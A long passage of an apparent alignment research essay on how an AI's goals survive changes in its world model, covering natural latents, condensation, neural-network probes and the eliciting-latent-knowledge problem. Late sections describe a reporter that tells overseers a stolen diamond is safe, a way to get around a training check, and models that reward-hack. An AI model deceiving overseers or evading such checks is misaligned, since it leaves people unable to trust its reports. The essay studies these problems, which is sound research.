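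A commenter on the article thought the whole difficulty came from the example. The commenter argued that nobody would seriously write a goal in terms of a fixed model of physics, and that an AI would learn what "programmer" means from experience and could repeat the learning process after changing its theory. The commenter still thought that getting agents to care about the outside world was a real problem. The objection is strong against AIXI-atomic, but the examples from which an AI learned a word may fit several concepts in its new theory, and learning from them again would not determine which concept is right.

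### Maps at several levels

People keep their concept of a wing when they learn about atoms. An engineer thinks about wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear power, and knows that all three descriptions apply to the same aeroplane. If an agent's model of the world had levels like these, a goal about diamonds could stay defined at the level of diamonds while the levels below it changed.

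Arbital's article reports that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent would have to fill in the lower level only where it needed the detail, and learn from evidence how the levels fit together. One suggested starting point is a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. A model can represent it either as logic gates or simply as addition. The earlier account of closed levels explains when a level's future can be predicted from that level alone, but it doesn't give an agent a way to assign probabilities to whole maps or to revise them.

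### Extending a concept with care

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from the view that agents move from one imperfect model to another and never reach a perfect one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which reliably came with permanent unconsciousness and decay of the brain. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI that kept the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons.

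Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for cases where features that used to occur together no longer do, so a concept that relied on them no longer has a clear meaning. In de Blanc's terms, many possible maps φ agree on every familiar case but disagree on new ones. Franklin and colleagues think that only mathematical concepts are safe from this. The definition of diamond looks mathematical, but it relies on "carbon atom", which can splinter even if we ignore borderline cases such as carbon-14.

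One proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new situations while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Current systems can fail at this even in very simple worlds. In the video game CoinRun, agents were trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so both "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

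A cautious agent would generate both goals, notice when they conflict and ask which one people meant. If it can't ask, it could maximise a mixture such as log R₁ + log R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are its scores on the two goals. The logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, so the agent can't abandon either goal. But if the goals compete for the same resources and each score is proportional to the share its goal receives, the agent will divide the resources equally, and with ten candidate goals the right one will get a tenth. The right goal must also be among the candidates, and nobody has a reliable way to ensure that.

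*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* instead proposes training an agent until it values diamonds, without defining diamond or requiring the agent to make as many as possible. A critic quoted in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* expects such training to produce goals about glittering things, stones cut in particular styles and being near diamonds. The reply is that these goals might exist alongside the intended one, and that fairly simple measures could strengthen the right goal. If the agent did come to value diamonds, it would have its own reason to keep track of them when its model changed, but it would still have to choose among the versions of "diamond" that the new model allowed.

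### Whether people have a method

De Blanc suggested studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) argues that humans mostly don't reinterpret them.

Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house and whose model of the world consists of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal takes a list of coins as input, which the new model doesn't provide. People have learned the same physics without crashing. Dai thinks this is because their everyday model still consists of themselves, other people and "dumb matter", their values still apply to that model, and they have only added some rules for when to consult physics. This is clever, because nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts that this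 approach will still work if people can run a vast number of copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

The usual example of a human ontological crisis is losing faith in God, which LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* describes as forcing a person to rebuild their preferences. Dai considers this a mild case at most, because a world of gods, people and matter is much like a world of people and matter with zero gods, and both are very different from a world of particles. One commenter disagreed and thought it is harder to learn that something doesn't exist than to learn that it is made of smaller parts. This seems right for the person involved, but gods are easier to handle with a translation rule, which can set their number to zero.

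Another commenter argued that human values already apply to the physical world, because the brain turns the world into a picture of people and objects and then judges the picture. Combining these steps gives a function from physical states to values, just as de Blanc combines U with φ. But this function includes every mistake the brain makes, so it values a convincing wax strawberry as highly as a real one. It also depends on how a brain would picture a group mind, which may vary with the person and how the case is described.

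Dai takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, which would justify some despair about meaning. A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions. Even if the robot must keep collecting coins in ordinary houses, there are countless ways to extend its goal to everything else. The corridor example supports the commenter, since several maps send the agent to the right end and differ only on places it didn't originally care about.

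The corridor and the carbon nucleus are both fairly easy tests. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that writers on the subject typically choose examples where it is moderately obvious what people would want. A method that gets these right may not help where people are unsure what they want.

The history of the definition of "death" is better evidence that people can do this, at least one concept at a time. They noticed that the old definition had stopped working, argued about what had mattered in it and settled on brain death for most purposes. Franklin and colleagues expect another revision if doctors learn to rebuild brains. Parliaments and dictionary editors do similar work all the time. But nobody has written this practice down as a procedure that a machine could follow. It also relies on people being able to change a definition after they see it fail, and they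 may not be able to change the goal of a very capable AI.

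## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

De Blanc's method requires fitting new maps for each pair of models, and it doesn't guarantee that a good map exists. With such a guarantee, an agent that expects to revise its theory could choose concepts that any later theory would still contain. The guarantee would also help a person who wants an AI with unfamiliar concepts to care about a familiar one.

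### Same predictions, different insides

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a reason to doubt that one mind's concepts can always be translated into another's. As Wentworth and Lorell (2025) summarize his point in *Natural Latents*, two models can make exactly the same testable predictions yet have radically different internal structures.

Suppose a machine reports the results of two coin tosses. The results always match, and two heads are as likely as two tails. In one model, the machine picks a two-headed or a two-tailed coin at random and tosses it twice. In another, it tosses an ordinary coin once and copies the result. Each possible record is as likely under one model as under the other, so no record can be evidence for one over the other, but only the first model contains a two-headed coin.

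Neural networks can differ in the same way. A linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so doubling the numbers in the first matrix and halving those in the second leaves the output unchanged. Much more drastic changes can also cancel out. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that, in one class of linear networks, most of the best possible solutions don't match one another internally. Yet the standard training method finds only solutions that do match, up to a rotation, even when the networks have different sizes and training data. The proof also suggests at least six ways this agreement can fail.

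Wentworth and Lorell see signs of similar agreement elsewhere. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers also find what look like human concepts inside neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when such agreement is certain.

### Two agents and two conditions

Their result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each combination of X₁ and X₂ has the same probability in both models, but the models may use different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities used to explain observations. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

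A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known. A Markov blanket mediates between what is inside it and what is outside it, and a die's bias mediates between the die's rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, because a good model should explain why its observables are related.

A latent is redundant if each observable is enough to determine it. A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour. A natural latent is a latent that both mediates and is redundant.

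*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a simple example. One artist draws random green and purple lines, then sends a copy with only the green lines to a second artist, who adds new purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent between the two finished pictures because anyone can see them in either picture, and once someone knows them, the purple lines in one picture don't help predict those in the other.

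The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant quantity. To see why, let Λ be a mediator and let R be a quantity that people can compute from either observable. Suppose that, for a given value of Λ, R equals r with probability p. One person computes R from X₁ and another computes it from X₂. Given Λ, the observables are independent, so both people get r with probability p². But they always get the same answer, so both get r with probability p. Therefore p = p², so p is 0 or 1, and R is a function of Λ.

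A natural latent is redundant, so if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, hers is a function of his. Bob's may also contain information she doesn't need. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

Alice can't get this guarantee from a weaker condition. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too, which makes her latent redundant. This argument covers the worst case, in which Bob's concepts are just raw data. A concept that fails the test may still translate well between two actual minds, but Alice can't be sure in advance.

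In the first model of the coin machine, the type of coin is a natural latent, because either toss reveals it and it determines both. In the second model, the result of the single real toss is a natural latent. The theorem matches "two-headed coin" with "the real toss came up heads", which carries the same information. But the models still differ on whether the machine has a two-headed coin, so Quine's point still partly holds.

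### Why most natural latents are approximate

An exact natural latent needs a quantity that both observables always agree on, and the observables must have nothing else in common. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) has an example that fits in a table. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then a random choice between two words on that topic. For the first two words, the probabilities are:

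```
                       second word
                 cat    dog    saw    hammer
first    cat     1/8    1/8     0       0
word     dog     1/8    1/8     0       0
         saw      0      0     1/8     1/8
         hammer   0      0     1/8     1/8
```

The topic is the natural latent. Either word reveals it, and within each block of the table the words are independent.

Now suppose that one time in a million the second word comes from the wrong topic. Every zero in the table becomes a small positive number. Since "cat" can now occur with "saw", any quantity that always comes out the same whether computed from the first word or the second must have the same value for "cat" as for "saw", and likewise for every other pair. The only such quantity is a constant, which can't explain why the words are related. With this tiny amount of noise, there is no longer an exact natural latent, although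 the topic is still almost as useful as before.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove an approximate version. The mediation error is the number of bits that one observable still provides about the other once the latent is known. The redundancy error for an observable is the number of bits of uncertainty about the latent that remain after seeing only that observable. They show that if someone knows a mediator, their uncertainty about a nearly redundant quantity is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

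Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk with many molecules gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the exact states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, explains why this holds for any observer. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, so even a superintelligence soon loses track of everything except conserved quantities, such as the gas's total energy, and any mind that predicts the gas well needs those quantities.

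In the coin example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Most of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 percent of cases where the bias is within 0.03 of one half and the majority could go either way. If each batch's error is taken to be 0.058 bits, the theorem implies that Carol's uncertainty about the first majority is at most about 0.12 bits once she knows the bias. The first batch determines its own majority, so its error can be counted as zero, which halves this limit.

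Neither quantity is a very good natural latent. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only about 0.94 bits. The bias accounts for all of the shared information, but no finite batch is enough to determine its exact value. One compromise is to record which of sixteen equal ranges contains the first batch's share of heads. That range leaves about 0.6 bits of the shared information unexplained, and knowing the second batch leaves about 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the range. Finer ranges would reduce the first error and increase the second.

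A looser definition of redundancy avoids the rounding. It requires only that, once one observable is known, the other adds little information about the latent. For the coin, a second batch adds about half a bit of information about the unrounded bias. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports on an attempt to prove that whenever a latent meets the looser definition, another meets the strict one almost as well. A computer-checked proof in 2026, produced with the help of AI models, showed that the total error under the strict definition need never exceed a fixed multiple of the total under the looser one. The first version gave a multiple of 1,771, and later work reduced it to 96. Numerical tests suggest the true figure is about 2. The coin's sixteen ranges have a total error of about 1.3 bits under the strict definition, compared with about 1 bit for the unrounded bias under the looser one.

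### A glider in two time slices

Suppose a 64-by-64 grid with wrapped edges is empty except for one glider. The observables are the whole grid at time 0 and the whole grid at time 100, when the glider has moved 25 squares diagonally. Alice's latent is the glider's starting position and pattern, which takes 16 bits to record. She can recover it from either grid, since she can move the later glider back 25 squares. The latent also mediates between the grids, because it determines both.

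Bob has no concept of a glider. His latent is the state of all 4,096 cells at time 40. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of his, and here that function is easy to write as a glider recogniser followed by a shift of ten squares.

This success depends less on gliders than it seems to, because the law of the game determines the later grid from the earlier one. The later grid is therefore an exact natural latent between the two, whatever it contains. If the grid is full of debris, the natural latent is the complete pattern of cells at time 100. That pattern includes the gliders along with every block and stray cell, but nothing in it distinguishes the gliders from the rest.

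Smaller observables can isolate the glider. Let the first be a small window at time 0, and the second a window 25 squares further along the diagonal at time 100. In half of all runs a glider passes through both windows, and in the other half both are empty. Whether a glider is on its way is an exact natural latent of one bit.

If debris between the windows, out of sight of both, destroys 1 percent of the gliders, an empty second window means either that no glider set out or that the debris destroyed one. Averaged over all runs, the second window leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about whether a glider set out, so Alice's concept still translates almost perfectly. If the debris destroys half the gliders, the uncertainty rises to about 0.69 bits. Bob might then use "a glider arrives" as his latent, and nobody could reliably work out from it whether one had set out.

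According to Wentworth and Lorell, if part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets scrambled, that part is an approximate natural latent between the start and end of the period. A glider's path lasts in this way through empty space but may not through debris.

### Agreeing on the observables

The whole grids and the small windows gave different natural latents for the same world, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice. It assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide up what they predict.

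This assumption matters when an agent changes its theory of physics. Suppose the observables are measurements of the two halves of a gemstone, and "diamond" is a natural latent between them. If a new theory makes the same predictions and has a latent that explains why the halves are alike, something in that theory must determine whether the stone is diamond. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this test to check whether a concept is likely to survive future theories.

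But both theories have to contain the observables. If the old theory describes the halves as arrangements of atoms and the new one has no atoms, the two can't agree on predictions about atoms. They may share only instrument readings. If those readings are two photographs, no natural latent between them can distinguish a real strawberry from a wax one that looks the same in both.

The agents must also agree closely on the probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. If it works, the output copies the input, and if it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob gives the same probability to it working. The message is a natural latent for Alice, but a constant is one for Bob, because he expects the input and output to be almost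 independent. Each latent has errors of only about a billionth of a bit. Their predictions differ by about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their latents differ by a million bits.

A commenter doubted that this was a flaw, because a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how a scientist divides up a subject. That seems correct, since Bob would already think the channel as likely as not to work if he compared fifty bits at both ends and they all matched. The essay also describes a way of constructing latents that limits the disagreement, though the limit weakens as the number of observables grows. Still, the example shows that two agents can't be sure they share concepts just because their predictions are roughly similar.

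### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but most scenes contain many things, each relevant to only some observations. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat works on a theory of how to organise a description of the world into such parts.

*Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, compares the theory to running an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Compressing everything into one notebook would save shelf space, but the clerk would have to fetch all of it every time. Writing a separate notebook for each question would repeat shared material, such as the differential equations that both fluid mechanics and population dynamics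 use.

In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and text length is measured in bits. To answer any set of questions, the clerk must fetch at least as many bits as the answers jointly contain. A perfect condensation achieves this minimum for every set of questions.

*Elementary Condensation* works through the earlier example with three words instead of two. There are four bits in all, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word within it. The cost depends on how someone files them:

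| Filing system | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 | Bits fetched for words 2 and 3 | Bits fetched for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in full, separately | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed once, under all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only, with word 1 in full | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Only the second system achieves the minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that any two systems close enough to the minimum must contain approximately the same information at the same places. When both reach the minimum exactly, each latent, taken together with all the broader ones above it, matches its counterpart in the other system. The agreement between natural latents is a special case, with one shared latent and everything else private to a single observable.

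Some data have no good condensation. Suppose two bits are independent coin tosses and a third is 1 exactly when they differ. No two of the bits share any information, so there is nothing to store in common, and all three have to be stored separately. But any two determine the third, so anyone who retrieves all three reads three bits that contain only two bits of information.

Eisenstat gives another case where we shouldn't expect a perfect match. A long random walk moves left or right at each step. One model records the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another cuts the walk at different times. Both explain the walk, because once the position at a cut is known, the steps before it give no further information about the steps after it. A few entries in one record nearly determine each entry in the other, though the entries don't match one to one. The same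 may happen when two people divide a tree into trunk, boughs and branches at slightly different points. Eisenstat wants more examples, and less artificial ones, to find out how widely the theory applies.

*Elementary Condensation* also describes a first test on neural networks. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, features extracted from a small network achieved 86 percent of the possible saving. On random twelve-token passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. The essay suggests that the observables were a poor choice for this data, since the fifth token of one random passage has little in common with the fifth token of another. The test didn't check the theory's main prediction, that two good condensations find the same concepts. One could check this by extracting features twice from different random starting points and comparing the results.

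### Functions that nobody can compute, and concepts that may not qualify

Both theories guarantee that a translation exists, but neither provides a practical way to find it. If Bob's latent were an encrypted grid, like those described earlier, Alice's glider would still be a function of it, but she couldn't compute that function in practice without the key. Condensation has the same problem because it counts only the text that clerks fetch, not the time they take to work out an answer from it. De Blanc's method is more limited, but it does produce a map.

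Wentworth also says that natural latents may show which variables, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, belong in a high-level law, but don't provide the law or determine how a mind should represent those variables. By the end of 2025, he and Lorell had shifted their main effort to looking for the next step beyond natural latents. One commenter thought the approach too narrow, and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for useful technologies.

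Another commenter suggested that concepts such as love and humour, and probably consciousness, may come naturally to humans because of how human minds work, but be much less natural for an AI. This would be a problem for anyone who hopes to point an AI at human values. Temperature is different, because chaos in the gas makes it a useful concept for any observer.

The theorem gives a partial answer. Let the observables be two people's reactions to the same joke, and suppose they nearly always agree because of whether the joke is funny. If an AI predicts both reactions and has a latent that explains the connection between them, that latent must nearly determine whether the joke is funny, even if the AI has no sense of humour. But this works only as far as the two people agree. When they disagree, neither reaction reveals what the other person finds funny, and the redundancy error is large.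 People disagree about fairness, dignity and what makes a life go well at least as much as they do about jokes.

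## Reading concepts out of neural networks

Testing whether one mind contains another's concepts is hard in people, because nobody can record everything a brain does. A neural network is much easier to inspect. It works in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and researchers can record or change any of these numbers. Together, the lists completely describe what the network is doing at a low level. The numbers have no labels, so finding a concept among them requires a recogniser.

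### Probes and memorisation

The simplest such recogniser is a probe, a small model that learns to read one concept from a network's internal activity. To look for parts of speech in a language model, researchers run the model on sentences in which people have labelled the nouns, verbs and so on. They record the activity at each word, train the probe to output the right label, and test it on new sentences.

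A high score can be misleading because the probe may use the network's activity only to identify the word "walk" and learn for itself that "walk" is usually a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears, and training the same kind of probe on these labels. The network can't have learned the random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. If it scores 97 percent on the real labels and 92 percent on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its high score is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

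Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of a network's activity, identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes with extra layers and were more selective. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their skill and their materials.

Others doubted that random labels make a fair comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues pointed out that "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but keeps one label throughout a control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. The network's activity also makes this easier because it identifies the current word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model scored about 94 percent on real parts of speech and 74 percent on random labels. Its selectivity,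 the gap between those scores, was the lowest in the comparison, but another test in the same study favoured it.

A more basic difficulty is that a probe can succeed even on a network with random weights. A network computes its activity from its input, so the activity can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activity, it contains exactly as much, and a powerful enough probe could recover anything that someone could work out from the sentence. Interpreting a probe's success therefore requires considering how much computation the probe has to do.

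Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this in bits, as the length of the message needed to convey all the labels to someone who already has the network's activity. The length depends on both the probe's complexity and its errors. By the same measure, the glider program was better than a table of answers. Suppose there are 10,000 words and 45 possible labels. A random label takes about 5.5 bits, so memorising a control task takes about 55,000 bits, whatever the network has learned. A probe for the real labels can be far shorter if the network already sorts words by part of speech. Voita and Titov argue that their measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't need carefully tuned probes.

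Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state was. To rule this out, the paper shuffled the labels among states from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

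### Swapping part of one run into another

Even a selective probe can't show that the network uses the concept. To test that, researchers change the network's internal activity and check whether its output changes as it would if the network used the concept. If the effects match those of corresponding changes to a simpler algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Take a task with four items, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results:

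```
                        items      left pair   right pair   answer
run 1                   A A B C    match       differ       no
run 2                   D E F F    differ      match        no
run 1 with the left
result from run 2                  differ      differ       yes
```

If a network works this way, some part of its activity should represent the result for the left pair. Copying that part from run 2 into run 1 should change the answer to "yes", even though both runs give "no" without the copying. The matching score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the corresponding swap.

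The result for the left pair may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's numbers as an equally long list of new variables. They assign some of these variables to "left pair", copy in their values from the other run, apply the map in reverse, and let the network finish. They usually don't know the right map, so they train one to maximize the matching score.

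### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
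3. In every layer, there is activity that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for each step of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

They consider these reasonable for most networks. The second, for example, almost certainly holds for a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights and exact arithmetic.

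The items above show how the proof works. Because different inputs produce different activity, the map can recover the whole input from any layer. It puts "left pair: match" in one new variable and a record of everything else in the spare ones. After the swap, the new variables combine "left pair: differ" with a record of A A B C. No ordinary run produces that combination, so the map can pair it with any activity, and it is built to pair it with activity that leads to "yes". The theorem covers only swaps that use values from real inputs. Within that limit, it is the counterpart for networks of Putnam's theorem about rocks, and it also gets the counterfactuals right.

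The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find maps by training them. They started with a small network that had learned the four-item task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the matching score fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that this layer no longer carries the separate results for the pairs in a usable form. With more powerful maps, the drop disappeared. The most powerful maps also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights.

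Training sometimes failed. For an algorithm that starts by copying the first item, every kind of map scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, because the network's activity does seem to identify the first item.

The next experiments used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the two names come in the same order the second time, then picks a name. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a powerful map, however, models of every size reached a matching score of 100 percent while their weights were still random. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

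The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later, and linear maps came close only when training was complete. The linear maps' scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance. The simplest map that worked therefore became simpler as the model learned, as we would expect from a preference for short recognisers.

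The maps also worked on sentences they had not seen in training, so they were not just lists of memorised answers. But they scored low when the test sentences used entirely new names. Sutter and colleagues don't know why the maps generalise as far as they do. Success on new sentences shows that the map and the network together follow a rule, but it can't show which of them contains the rule. In a random network that can't do the task, the rule almost certainly comes from the map, just as the moves of Aaronson's chess-playing waterfall come from whoever translates them.

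Sutter and colleagues describe the choice of maps as a dilemma. A search limited to linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores in other ways, and there is evidence that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. But researchers who allow any map will find whatever algorithm they look for. The team found no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and recommends deciding case by case. They leaned toward linear maps, whose scores followed the model's real ability, but couldn't justify that preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

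Counting bits could help here, as it did with gliders. It should be enough to reject a map that contains the whole algorithm, but not to choose between two maps of similar length.

### The reporter that imitates its audience

The simplest function that fits the data may sometimes be the wrong one. In the best-known example, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI guards the diamond in the vault described earlier. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

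Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A human simulator uses only the footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the simulator answers that the diamond is still on the pedestal, while the translator answers that it is not.

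The earlier remedy for a recogniser that detects the wrong thing was to test it on cases where the wrong thing and the intended one don't occur together. Here, people can't label those cases correctly. Mislabelled training cases make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces people's mistakes and so fits the data better than the translator.

Preferring simplicity doesn't reliably help either. The length of a human simulator depends on how people reason, while the length of a translator depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits and the translator takes 1,000 bits for each of the predictor's concepts. With 2,000 concepts, the translator takes 2 million bits and is simpler. With 50,000, it takes 50 million, so a preference for simplicity selects the simulator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* treats the problem as hardest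 when the two sets of concepts are badly mismatched and the human's model is the simpler one. A method that works on today's AI could therefore fail on a more capable successor.

One objection is that people could use AI assistants to judge harder cases. A simulator would then have to imitate both the people and their assistants, so it would grow too. It is unclear whether it would grow as fast as the translator.

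Penalising slow reporters may help, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a simulator has to interpret the footage from scratch. Christiano and colleagues thought this gave the translator a real but not guaranteed advantage, since translating a complicated enough predictor could take longer than imitating a person.

A simulator uses only the footage and the plan, so trainers could also reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this. It could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person might believe after seeing the footage. Its answers would then change with the predictor's state without translating that state.

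In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that some training method solves the problem even in the worst case. The worst case may also be uncommon. Nobody has shown that ordinary training on large models tends to produce human simulators, and the argument shows only that neither accuracy on easy cases nor simplicity rules them out.

### Could a reporter extend human concepts by itself?

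Some alignment researchers have argued that a method that reliably produces good reporters would be suspiciously powerful. They define an automated ontology identifier as a method that takes a suitable predictor and people's answers to a set of easy cases, and returns a reporter. The reporter must never output "yes" when the true answer is "no", and must output "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set.

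When such a method answers "yes" on a new case, the answer is certain to be right, so people can add the case to the easy set, train another predictor and apply the method again. If they can always find a predictor that does the necessary computation, the process stops only when no cases are left. People who started with a small set of answers about diamonds in ordinary vaults would then have correct answers about every case, however strange.

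Those who make this argument think the result is implausible, though they don't claim to have found a contradiction. They reason that extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people care about, and the original answers contained no information about that. Their example is surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and soon starves. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, a reporter would have to treat mirror images differently in the two cases. It could refuse to answer, but it would then have to distinguish mirror-imaging, which is a reason to refuse, from turning the dog around, which is not.

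One reply is that not every case needs a true answer. A reporter could answer the clear cases, including many that people can't check, and say "ambiguous" for the rest. An AI looking for a plan that keeps the diamond safe could then choose one whose outcome is clear. Another reply is that the argument assumes its conclusion. It began with cases that have an objective answer, but in the worrying examples the meaning of the question is in doubt. If those count as cases too, it is much harder to believe that people can always find a suitable predictor.

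These replies seem to defeat the formal argument, which in any case doesn't show that the process ever finishes. If each round adds only one case, for example, the process may never cover an infinite set. The dog example is still a useful warning, because a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would label the dog healthy, and a reporter couldn't tell from their earlier answers that they would regret that label.

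### Human concepts in large models

Recent work has found many recognisable concepts in large language models using fairly simple maps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved J-lens, a tool that uses a single linear map at each layer to list concepts the model is representing there. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did. Judging by the experiments with random networks, a linear map is weak enough that its success is evidence about the model.

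Some concepts may not need a trained map. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out single neurons by which texts made them fire and how they affected a model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The interpretability company Goodfire has also reported that most neurons have one identifiable role. A blogger, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thought the work was good but noted that outsiders can't tell whether it carries over to leading models whose designs are secret. The blogger also recalled that the field set out partly to anticipate how models will behave in unexpected situations. A label based on the texts that made a neuron fire is weaker evidence in such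 situations.

Probes can also detect behaviour that matters for safety. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a reward, and that probes can detect it at scale. This is encouraging for the vault problem because it suggests that some facts a model's output may conceal are easy to read from its internals. But researchers could train and check these probes only on cheating they could recognise.

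The evidence that different models arrive at the same concepts is weaker. The "platonic representation hypothesis" is that they do, because they are all modelling the same world. The blogger tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, asserts that it is right and concludes that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. The proof that Ziyin and Chuang describe supports something similar for a class of linear networks, but large language models are not linear. Agreement between two models is also informative only under simple maps, because a powerful enough map will find any concept in a model that keeps all the information in its input. Even then, models that learned from much the same human writing could share concepts because of the writing and not because of the world. Any human concepts found in them could also come from that writing, and an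 AI that learned mainly from sensors or experiments might organise things differently.

### Translating activity into text

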